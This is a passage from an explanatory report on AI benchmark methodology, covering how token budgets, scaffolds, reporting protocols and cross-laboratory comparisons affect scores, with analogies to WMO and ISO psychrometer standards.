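| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling | Curve at the largest budget |
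|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | Level for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | Level for some, rising slowly for others |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 | Rising for all six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 | Rising for one model without feedback, two with it |
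| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | Level for the two oldest, rising for most later ones |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | – | Rising for all ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | – | Rising for three of five |

HealthBench passes the levelling-off test easily, and SWE-Bench Pro passes it for most purposes. Terminal-Bench has levelled off less clearly than its small gain suggests. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above their usual levels would improve software benchmark scores little, but they raised the Terminal-Bench budget by only about a third. At the same rate, doubling it would add nearly 3 points.

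The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. That is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam average about 12 points but vary widely, with margins of 10 or 11 points. The FrontierMath sample is also small, with twelve tasks and ten attempts at each. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve level if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. A single late success on FrontierMath adds 0.8 points, enough to make a level curve count as rising.

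### What a level curve can hide

A curve may level off because the model is stuck. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score. A benchmark can also have no tasks left that separate strong models. The ventilated wet bulb differs from these cases because it still responds to humidity after it has stopped responding to airflow.

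The curves in this experiment also cannot fall, because a model that gives the right answer and then changes it still gets credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

Even a curve that is truly level may be level for only one way of spending the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median, the rate rose from 50% with one long attempt to 78% with ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%. The short attempts overtook the long one at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, they needed at least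 5 million tokens to overtake it, and the final gains were only 3 to 6 points. The HealthBench score therefore rises strongly with more attempts, even though it barely changes with a longer one. The higher rate is useful only to someone who can recognise the best of ten answers, which is much harder for medical advice than for answers a program can test.

Feedback makes a similar difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it did not.

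FrontierMath shows the limit of the wet-bulb precedent most clearly, because the older models levelled off on it and most of the later ones kept improving. The airflow a psychrometer needs depends on the instrument and hardly at all on the air it measures, whereas a benchmark's token budget has to suit the model being tested. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the levelling-off test as new models arrive. The newest of the six main models dates from March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

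All these results also come from one scaffold, which the researchers deliberately kept simple. They regard their gains as a conservative lower bound. A better scaffold might make the HealthBench curve rise or another curve level off sooner.

### AISI's simulated network attack

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI cites an improvement of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This figure comes from AISI's tests on simulated networks of this kind, and OpenAI does not say whether it is relative or in percentage points.

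AISI's step counts strongly suggest that the 59% gain is relative. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, the best result of any model before Mythos Preview. A gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 steps, more than Opus completed. A relative gain of 59% would take a model from about 10 steps to 16, a rise of 19 percentage points.

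Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and its average was still rising at 100 million tokens. A later version, which levelled off in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. No model AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a laboratory with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions. But the network had no active defenders, and most models made only 5 or 10 attempts at the full budget.

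AISI found a similar pattern on its short hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. A score that rises this way fails the levelling-off test equally at every budget until it nears 100%. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out at 5.4 points per doubling. The security company Irregular, which limited turns instead of tokens, found continued gains on its own hacking tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

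### Fixing one token budget

A single token limit is the simplest rule, and AISI uses one to track progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without such a low limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

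The drawback of this choice is that the limit affects the trend as well as the level. In AISI's later analysis, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. But the steeper trend fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. Even if a low limit stays the same from year to year, it can make progress look slower than it would with more tokens.

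A fixed limit can also decide which model wins. In an invented example, models A and B have scores that depend on the budget t, in millions of tokens, as follows:

score of A = 40 + 10·log₁₀(t)

score of B = 25 + 25·log₁₀(t)

| Budget | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40 | 25 |
| 10 million tokens | 50 | 50 |
| 100 million tokens | 60 | 75 |

A laboratory that fixes the budget at 1 million tokens will report that A leads by 15 points, and one that fixes it at 100 million will report that B leads by 15. Both results are correct, and repeating the runs won't remove the difference. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets and to finish higher, so such reversals may be rare between successive models from one developer. They seem more likely between models that work differently, such as one that answers quickly and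 one that explores first.

Tokens are also an inconsistent unit. Developers sometimes change how their software splits text into tokens, and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that this can change the count for identical text by a double-digit percentage. If a new version counts 20% more tokens for the same text, a fixed limit allows a sixth less text. At 5.4 points per doubling, the score would drop by about 1.4 points. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that some researchers include failed attempts in their counts and others do not, which makes their results hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

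### Fixing cost or time

A limit in dollars avoids some of these problems, since neither a customer nor an attacker cares how a developer counts tokens. It can also change which model leads. Suppose that in the invented example A costs $1 per million tokens and B costs $0.25. With a limit of 5 million tokens, A leads 47 to 42. With a limit of $5, A still gets 5 million tokens, but B gets 20 million and leads 58 to 47.

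A fixed dollar budget buys more tokens as prices fall. If the price of B halves the next year, $5 will buy 40 million tokens and the score will rise from 58 to 65, although the model is the same. That rise is real for someone assessing misuse, because an attacker with $5 can now achieve more, but it is an error for someone tracking the progress of models, much like the false humidity trend at a station where the wind has changed. It is better to publish token counts alongside the costs, with input and output separate where their prices differ, so that readers can apply new prices to old results. Freezing prices at a certain date would leave models released later without a price.

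Time limits are easy to set and suit people who are waiting for an answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has used limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task. But a model's speed depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other customers are using it. The same model could therefore score lower on a busy afternoon, which makes time the least repeatable of these budgets.

### Reporting the whole curve

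McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. Readers can then find the budget that matters to them and see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. In the invented example, a curve of score against budget would show why the two laboratories disagree.

An evaluator doesn't have to run a separate test for each budget if the software records when each success occurs, because runs at the largest budget then provide the rest of the curve. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. A model told its limit might work faster and do better at a small budget than the curve indicates, so a few points are worth checking with separate runs.

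At the largest budget, a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but a university group with twenty models to test may not be able to. AISI is trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens have stopped improving results on harder tasks, which is effectively a levelling-off test.

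Two models also have no single ranking if their curves cross. People who need to rank models, or to decide whether one has passed a safety threshold, will still pick a point on the curve. Unless the evaluator names that point in advance, each developer can choose the one where its own model looks best.

### Reporting cost per success

Irregular, like OpenAI, favours reporting the average cost of a success. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises because more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget.

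Another invented example shows the drawback. An evaluator makes 100 attempts at a task, and every failed attempt uses its whole allowance.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $450 | $22.50 |
| $20 | 30 | $1,600 | $53 |

Cost per success is lowest with a $5 budget, but the model succeeds 50% more often with $20, so the most economical budget is smaller than the one at which the score levels off. An attacker who gets only one try, or who values success at far more than $53, would choose the larger budget. Cost per success also depends on prices, and it is undefined when the model never succeeds, which is common on the hardest tasks.

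If a score passes the levelling-off test, an evaluator can fix one budget well above the point where the curve flattens and recheck it with each new generation of models. If it doesn't, the most defensible choice is to run every model up to the same large limit, publish the curve, and name one budget for the headline comparison before seeing any results. The evaluator can also report cost per success alongside that comparison, with the date of the prices.

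## Writing the protocol and checking that laboratories agree

After choosing a scaffold and a budget, evaluators have to describe the set-up precisely enough for another laboratory to repeat it. WMO's specification for psychrometers is a good model because it tightly restricts some conditions and allows more variation in others, usually for a physical reason.

### How WMO specifies a psychrometer

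WMO asks observers to follow its recommendations "as far as practicable". Each main recommendation guards against a known error, and most leave some latitude.

| Recommendation | Error it prevents | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Draw air past the bulbs at 2.2 to 10 m/s | Weak evaporation, which makes the air seem too humid | More than a fourfold range of speeds |
| Shield both bulbs from radiation | Heating by the sun and warm surfaces | Preferably at least two shields |
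| Keep the fan motor's heat and the exhaust air away from the bulbs | Warm or damp air reaching the thermometers | No figure, only "the greatest care" for the motor |
| Use distilled water and a clean, closely fitting sleeve | Impurities that change the vapour pressure of the water | None for a visibly dirty sleeve; otherwise a change at least once a week |
| Wait for a steady wet-bulb reading | Reading the bulb before it has finished cooling | 2 or 3 minutes with a fan; without one, about 15 minutes after fitting a new sleeve, or 30 if the water is much warmer or colder than the air |
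| Read the dry bulb, the wet bulb and the dry bulb again | A change in the air between readings | Nearest 0.1 °C |

WMO can be relaxed about airspeed because the psychrometer coefficient hardly changes within that range, whereas dirt shifts the reading at any speed.

The speed limits apply at sea level. Higher up, observers should raise them in inverse proportion to air density. Where the air is 20% thinner, a little above 2,000 m, the range becomes 2.75 to 12.5 m/s, which keeps the mass of air flowing past the bulbs about the same. An AI protocol could likewise raise its token budget when a new model splits the same text into more tokens.

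### Where the standards differ

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Humidity with a Psychrometer* has separate methods for aspirated and sling instruments. The aspirated method gives relative humidity to within 3 percentage points, or to within 2 if the user has better thermometers and knows the difference between the wet and dry bulbs to within 0.1 °C. The sling method gives it to within 5 points and requires knowing that difference only to within 0.3 °C. An observer who has only a sling can still follow the standard, and readers know how far to trust the result.

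In the aspirated method, the user also repeats the measurement in steady air until three successive temperature differences between the bulbs agree to within 0.2 °C, or 0.1 °C for the more accurate version. This stopping rule is more reliable than a fixed waiting time, because a thick thermometer takes longer to settle than a thin one.

ASTM and WMO disagree on several details. ASTM sets the minimum airspeed at 3 m/s, considers a second shield unnecessary, and tells the user to read the wet bulb first. A psychrometer with an airflow of 2.5 m/s would meet WMO's specification but not ASTM's. The difference hardly matters if the coefficient has already levelled off at 2.5 m/s, as it had in Harrison and Wood's wind tunnel. ISO's *Atmospheres for conditioning and testing* (1985) leaves more open, specifying the method but not every detail of the instrument, to avoid excluding good designs that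 different countries already accept.

### An AI protocol in the same form

Evaluators can draw on four documents, though none is a complete protocol:

- OpenAI has the fullest reporting list for agents. It asks for the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and other distortions.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the best-practice guide of July 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts it, but the International Network issued it. It covers automatically graded tests and refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents.
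- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It concerns how well developers report a test, not how good the test is.
- NIST published its guide, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft and took comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network's guide still cited that draft in July.

These documents mostly list what to report. The table below puts their advice into WMO's form. The latitudes are suggestions that draw on experiments such as Anthropic's on memory limits and Starace's on scaffolds.

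| Item | What to write down | Error it prevents | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider and date of the test | A different or degraded model under the same name | None |
| Reasoning setting | Mode, effort level and temperature | Unequal amounts of reasoning | None within a comparison |
| Prompt | Full text, including worked examples | Differences in help or instructions | Rewordings that a trial shows to be harmless |
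| Scaffold | Name, version and exact code | Unnoticed updates | Logged repairs, if the evaluator reruns the affected tasks |
| Tools | Every tool, and any internet access | A missing tool, or answers from the web | None |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost | Unequal effort | Any value on the level part of the curve |
| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them | Confusing a best-of-ten score with an average | Extra attempts, if the rule yields an average |
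| Computing environment | Memory, processors and software versions | Crashes that have nothing to do with the model | A range over which scores do not change |
| Scoring | Code that extracts answers; any AI judge and its instructions | Marking right answers wrong | None |
| Refusals | Their number, and which safeguards were on | Mistaking a refusal for inability | Depends on the claim |
| Failed runs | Their number and causes, and the rule for repeating them | Blaming the model for a provider's fault | Repeats only for outside faults |

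The rows on scoring and prompts differ because the International Network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator judges them. It advises judging every model's answers the same way. Prompts and settings may vary when the aim is strong elicitation.

The last row needs more attention than it usually gets. OpenAI's list mentions refusals but not runs cut short by a provider's error. In Starace's experiment, how such runs are treated could halve a model's gap between scaffolds. An evaluator who writes the rule for these runs after seeing the results can choose the more convenient figure.

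Like METR, the International Network wants evaluators to keep the questions for tuning prompts separate from those for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, though it says the absolute number of questions in the tuning set matters more. With a benchmark of 100 questions, the final test might have 25. If the model gets about half of them right, the standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 are scored.

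STREAM adds two recommendations that would help with latitude. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report results under alternative test conditions, which would show readers how sensitive the score is, and to describe the type of question and the scoring method. They cite OpenAI's report on o3, for which OpenAI used a published laboratory-protocol test but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. OpenAI said it did this to make the test harder and more realistic. Without a note of the change, readers might have compared the result with scores on the original version.

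Some details of a dangerous-capability test could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

### Testing the written protocol

Two laboratories can follow the same protocol and still differ in something nobody thought to specify. The only way to find such differences is for several laboratories to measure the same thing and compare results.

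WMO's trial compared Assmann-type psychrometers from ten countries. The instruments that agreed well drew air at more than 2.2 m/s, the minimum in WMO's specification. WMO adds that some instruments on the market do not fully comply, so a buyer cannot rely on the name "Assmann" alone.

A later trial shows how hard such comparisons are to run. From November 2008 to October 2009, WMO tested 29 thermometer screens and shields and 17 humidity sensors side by side in Ghardaïa, in the Algerian desert. Lacombe's *Results of the WMO Intercomparison of Thermometer Screens / Shields and Hygrometers* reports more than 500,000 minutes of data for most of the instruments. None of the humidity sensors was a wet bulb, so the humidity part of the trial is more useful for its method than as evidence about psychrometers.

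The organisers had no true air temperature to compare with, so they had to choose a reference from among the instruments being compared. An ISO standard suggests that the screen that is cooler by day and warmer by night is likely to be closest to the truth, so they chose a thermometer in one of the screens with a fan. The large Stevenson screens agreed well with it, though most responded more slowly. Nearly all the small screens without fans read warmer, some by about 0.5 °C.

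As a group, the screens with fans were no cooler than the others on clear, calm days, although they should have been. Lacombe suspects poor designs or faults in the fans. These screens would have met a protocol that required only "artificial ventilation", but might have failed one that required a measured airspeed.

The humidity sensors had a different kind of reference, a hygrometer that cools a mirror until dew forms on it. An electrical overload disabled it from May 2009. The organisers replaced it with the average of two electronic probes, which they used only when the two agreed to within 1 percentage point. Five of the eight models stayed within 3 points of this average at least 98% of the time, two stayed within 4 points, and one differed by up to 12. But three of the five best models, including the reference itself, used sensors from the same manufacturer, Vaisala, so some of the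 agreement may reflect a shared design.

Lacombe notes that the dry desert air may have helped the sensors do so well, so the results may not carry over to other climates. In *COAT Project* (2024), García Izquierdo, Hernandez and colleagues later compared thermometer shields in the Arctic. WMO compares laboratories as well as instruments, and its *Intercomparison in the field of temperature, humidity and pressure* (2021) is a draft protocol for one such laboratory comparison in its African region.

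### The AI institutes' joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a similar comparison on a small scale. In October and November 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They met weekly and recorded their settings.

One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the institutes traced the differences to token limits and how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

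On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. Singapore gave four examples and the UK gave none, both with basic instructions. The US also gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. SQuAD2.0 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between institutes |
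|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

The UK and US institutes gave margins of only 0.3 to 0.6 points for their scores. Someone who saw only the UK's 73.3 ± 0.4 on SQuAD2.0 would not have expected another careful laboratory to get 82.7 from the same model. Three institutes are too few to estimate the spread between laboratories well, but on SQuAD2.0 it was clearly much larger than the margins.

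The GSM8K result is the better argument for joint testing. The institutes had agreed on the obvious settings, but the main problem was in a part of the software that few people would have specified in a protocol. If Singapore had worked alone, it might have published 89.9% as the model's score.

Evaluators find it harder than meteorologists do to decide which of two results to trust. According to ASTM, most mistakes with a psychrometer leave the wet bulb too warm, so when two careful observers disagree, the lower wet-bulb reading is probably the better one. Many mistakes in AI testing lower the score, as the one in Singapore did, but memorised answers and flawed tasks can raise it, so the higher score is not always the better one. The institutes had to read the model's answers to find out which score to trust.

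Two larger exercises followed. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The third exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the same three leaders. Ma, Howroyd and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise that focused on how to test agents rather than on the scores. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members, including the Commission's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests.

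UK AISI reports that agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise on conversations, rates reached about 99%. UK AISI treats the drop as only a possible sign that agents are harder to keep safe, because the models, topics and amounts of data also changed.

These results compare languages and models, so they do not show how closely the laboratories agree. To measure that, at least two institutes would have to run the same model on the same tasks in the same language, as the three did in 2024. That pilot used single questions without tools. Long agent tasks have more settings that can differ, so results could well vary more between laboratories.

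### Comparing published scores

Outside such exercises, readers have to compare whatever developers and researchers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

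Reuel and colleagues drew on public databases, which may omit settings that developers mention in footnotes, so the true rate of disclosure is probably somewhat higher. The disagreement between organisations is harder to dismiss.

SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing bugs, shows what a reader can do with scores from different sources. Researchers have published more detail about it than about most benchmarks, though it is no longer the best test of leading models. The table lists scores for models from four developers. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers.

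| Model | Developer | Score | Conditions given with the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 80.8% | Maximum reasoning setting; average of 25 runs | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 65.5% | 100 tasks; full scaffold; average of two runs | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 63.5% | 100 tasks; full scaffold; average of two runs | Zhang and colleagues |
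| Devstral-2 | Mistral | 63.5% | All 500 tasks; minimal scaffold; average of ten runs | Bjarnason and colleagues |

GPT-5.4 and Devstral-2 have the same score, but this doesn't show that they are equally good, because they attempted different sets of tasks in different scaffolds. In Zhang and colleagues' own minimal scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 55.0%, 8.5 points below Devstral-2. That gap doesn't show that Devstral-2 is better either, because two scaffolds that researchers call "minimal" may be different programs, and the 100 tasks may be harder on average than the full 500.

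Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks in the same scaffold, so the two models' results are comparable, but the 2-point gap between them could be noise.

Opus 4.6 leads Devstral-2 by 17 points, which is far too much to be chance. But Devstral-2's score fell by 29 points when Bjarnason and colleagues changed its scaffold, so the lead may not come from the model alone. The scores can be used to compare the two systems, each a model with its scaffold, but not to conclude that Opus 4.6 is the better model.

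Gringras and Salahshoor use the same benchmark to illustrate how conditions might compound. They start from the 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker scaffold and no tools, until the score reaches 9.9%. Even if each of nine changes keeps 95% of the score, only 63% of it remains at the end, and if each keeps 90%, 39% remains. The 9.9% is an estimate, because six of the nine steps are estimated from similar comparisons and the other three also involve a change of model. Multiplying the steps also assumes that they act independently, but a good scaffold may make up for a weak prompt.

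### What academic papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* mainly examines what researchers disclose. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models on work in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They obtained machine-readable full texts for 4,766 and used an AI model to search them for the test settings. Each percentage in the table covers only the papers to which the setting applies.

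| Detail | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The last figure is 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026, so reporting is improving from a very low base. Reporting is poor in every field. Only 2.4% of programming papers disclosed everything, and none of the 705 education papers did. Medical papers gave the test date 28% of the time, compared with 5% for programming papers.

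Journals may affect how much detail papers report. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version, 50.9% the date and 49.1% the exact prompt.

Some of the omissions are less serious than they look. A researcher who typed questions into a chatbot and used no tools may have seen no reason to mention tools, and a reader could often guess that none were used. The 4,766 papers may also not be typical, since the auditors could retrieve only about a quarter of the full texts. A missing setting leaves readers unable to tell which results they can compare, but it does not make a result wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out.

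The missing dates hampered the audit itself. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time. If a paper gave no test date, they generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. With that assumption, the median lag was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on that index. Among the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median lag was 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, so the assumption may not explain the whole difference. The size of the lag remains uncertain because most papers omit the test date, which takes one line to report.

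Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that journal editors would enforce and funders would require for grants. Funders would also help pay for access to current models. A checklist costs little and would probably fix omissions such as the date. It would not have revealed the fault in Singapore's software, because researchers can report only the settings they know about.

### Moving measurement to third parties

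A more ambitious remedy is to have independent laboratories do the measuring. A single outside laboratory can run every model under the same conditions, so differences between laboratories no longer affect the comparison. It also has less reason than a developer to choose flattering settings. Outsiders already disclose somewhat more. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records included none.

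NIST has started to build such a service. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme called AITE, which tests models on data their developers have not seen, making it harder for a model to score well by memorising the answers. NIST plans to expand the scheme in four phases and warns against reading too much into the early results, because the first phase will cover few datasets and tasks.

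Outside laboratories may not know how to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to do this, and a laboratory without such help might publish scores that are too low. But this guidance also gives the developer some influence over its own test, so the laboratory should publish any advice it receives. Outsiders may also get an inferior copy of the model. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, and it advises checking early results against published scores.

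Money is another difficulty, and the Network admits that it does not know which of its recommendations an evaluator with limited resources should put first. Secrecy also prevents people outside the laboratory from checking hidden questions for mistakes, which can be common. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in nearly a third of the tasks in a well-known public benchmark.

The most serious objection is to relying on one laboratory. If its software has a fault, every score may be wrong, and no other laboratory has results that would reveal the error. The pilot exercise uncovered the fault in Singapore's software only because two other institutes had run the same test.

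Meteorology offers a precedent for outside checks but not for a single central laboratory. For the Algerian trial, Météo-France, the French weather service, calibrated almost all the sensors at its own laboratory and supplied its own thermometers for most of the screens. Algerian staff checked daily that every instrument was recording, and the manufacturers did not grade their own instruments. But national weather services take their own daily readings, and WMO accepts their established practice for screens.

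In the AI equivalent, developers would keep publishing scores while outside laboratories repeated a sample of the tests. Before testing anything new, each laboratory could run the same open model on the same tasks and publish the result. A laboratory whose score fell outside an agreed tolerance would look for a fault before proceeding. The laboratories would need identical copies of this reference model, run at the same numerical precision. They would also have to replace it from time to time, because a laboratory cannot detect faults in how its software handles tools by running an old model that makes little use of them.

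## Converting results obtained under different conditions

Readers who find two scores from different scaffolds would like to convert one into the other, as meteorologists do with wet-bulb readings. A wet bulb may read 15.0 °C in a strong airflow and 16.2 °C in still air of the same temperature and humidity. Meteorologists can calculate the same humidity from both readings by using the right coefficient for each exposure, so weather stations do not all need the same instrument.

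### What the conversion depends on

Meteorologists can convert readings because they know the physical relation between them. The psychrometer formula fixes the form of the correction and leaves only one number, A, to find. They also have an independent reference, such as the dew-point instrument in Harrison and Wood's wind tunnel. A coefficient found in one parcel of air also works in another, as long as the instrument and airflow stay the same. If it did not, observers would have to know the humidity before they could choose the coefficient for measuring it.

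This last condition holds best in a strong airflow. It failed when Purwowibowo and colleagues slowed their fan, and Harrison and Wood's wind correction worked much less well at Cardington than at Reading.

### A coefficient settled by agreement

ISO 4677, the 1985 standard for aspirated and whirled psychrometers, deals with a psychrometer coefficient, A, that nobody knew exactly. The accepted formula for the Assmann aspirated psychrometer implied an A of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin, and the one for whirled instruments implied 6.6 to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the temperature. Each figure was uncertain by about 10%, enough to change a calculated relative humidity from 50.0% to 51.8% at 20 °C. But specialists knew that the true coefficients of the two instruments differed by much less than 10%.

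ISO therefore treated A = 6.7 for both instruments as the definition of the prevailing humidity scale. It left the relation between that scale and true humidity as "a question for the future". Laboratories that have measured their own coefficient may use it if it lies between 6.5 and 6.9; otherwise, they must use the nearer limit.

The shared coefficient, A, also depends on the instrument's design. In an Assmann-type instrument, a polished shield cuts the radiant heat reaching the wet bulb to about a third. If the inside of the shield were black, A would be about 8% higher than for a whirled instrument, and the airflow would have to rise from 2 to about 16 m/s to remove the difference.

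The convention lets laboratories with different instruments report the same humidity for the same air. For a manufacturer and a customer testing the same material, that agreement may matter more than the true humidity. ISO can also state a margin of 2 or 3 percentage points, depending on the instrument and thermometers.

However, that margin excludes any gap between the agreed scale and true humidity, so a reader who takes it as the total error will be overconfident. The convention can also require a laboratory to disregard good evidence. A laboratory that correctly finds its instrument has a coefficient of 7.2 must still use 6.9. If its bulbs read 20 and 15 °C at 1000 hPa, it will report 58.2% instead of 57.5%. The error would be larger in drier air.

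WMO's coefficient for a wet bulb in a strong airflow, 6.53, is 2.5% below ISO's. At 50% relative humidity, this changes the calculated humidity by about half a percentage point, which seems small in this case.

### Applying one model's correction to another

AI evaluators have no formula that relates scores from different scaffolds and no independent measure of capability, but they can use scores alone to test whether a correction carries over from one model to another.

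Starace's results on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, allow such a test. The fairest pair of scaffolds to compare is planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor, which had identical tools. The table gives Level 2 scores and excludes runs affected by the provider's fault. The correction is the number of points added to a planner-actor-rater score to get the planner-then-executor score. The last two columns show the error when an evaluator borrows the correction from Opus or Gemini. A positive error means the prediction is too high. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

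| Model | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Correction | Error with Opus's correction | Error with Gemini's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7 | 24.5 | −26.2 | +24.9 | +37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4 | 71.0 | −3.5 | +2.2 | +14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.7 | 82.4 | −1.3 | – | +12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.2 | 86.0 | +10.9 | −12.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | 82.2 | +4.3 | −5.6 | +6.6 |

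Opus's correction works well for Sonnet but badly for Haiku. Over all ten pairs of models, applying one model's correction to another's scores gives an average error of 16 points, compared with only 9 if the scores are left unconverted. Haiku causes much of the error, but even without it, the average error is 8 points with another model's correction and 5 with no conversion.

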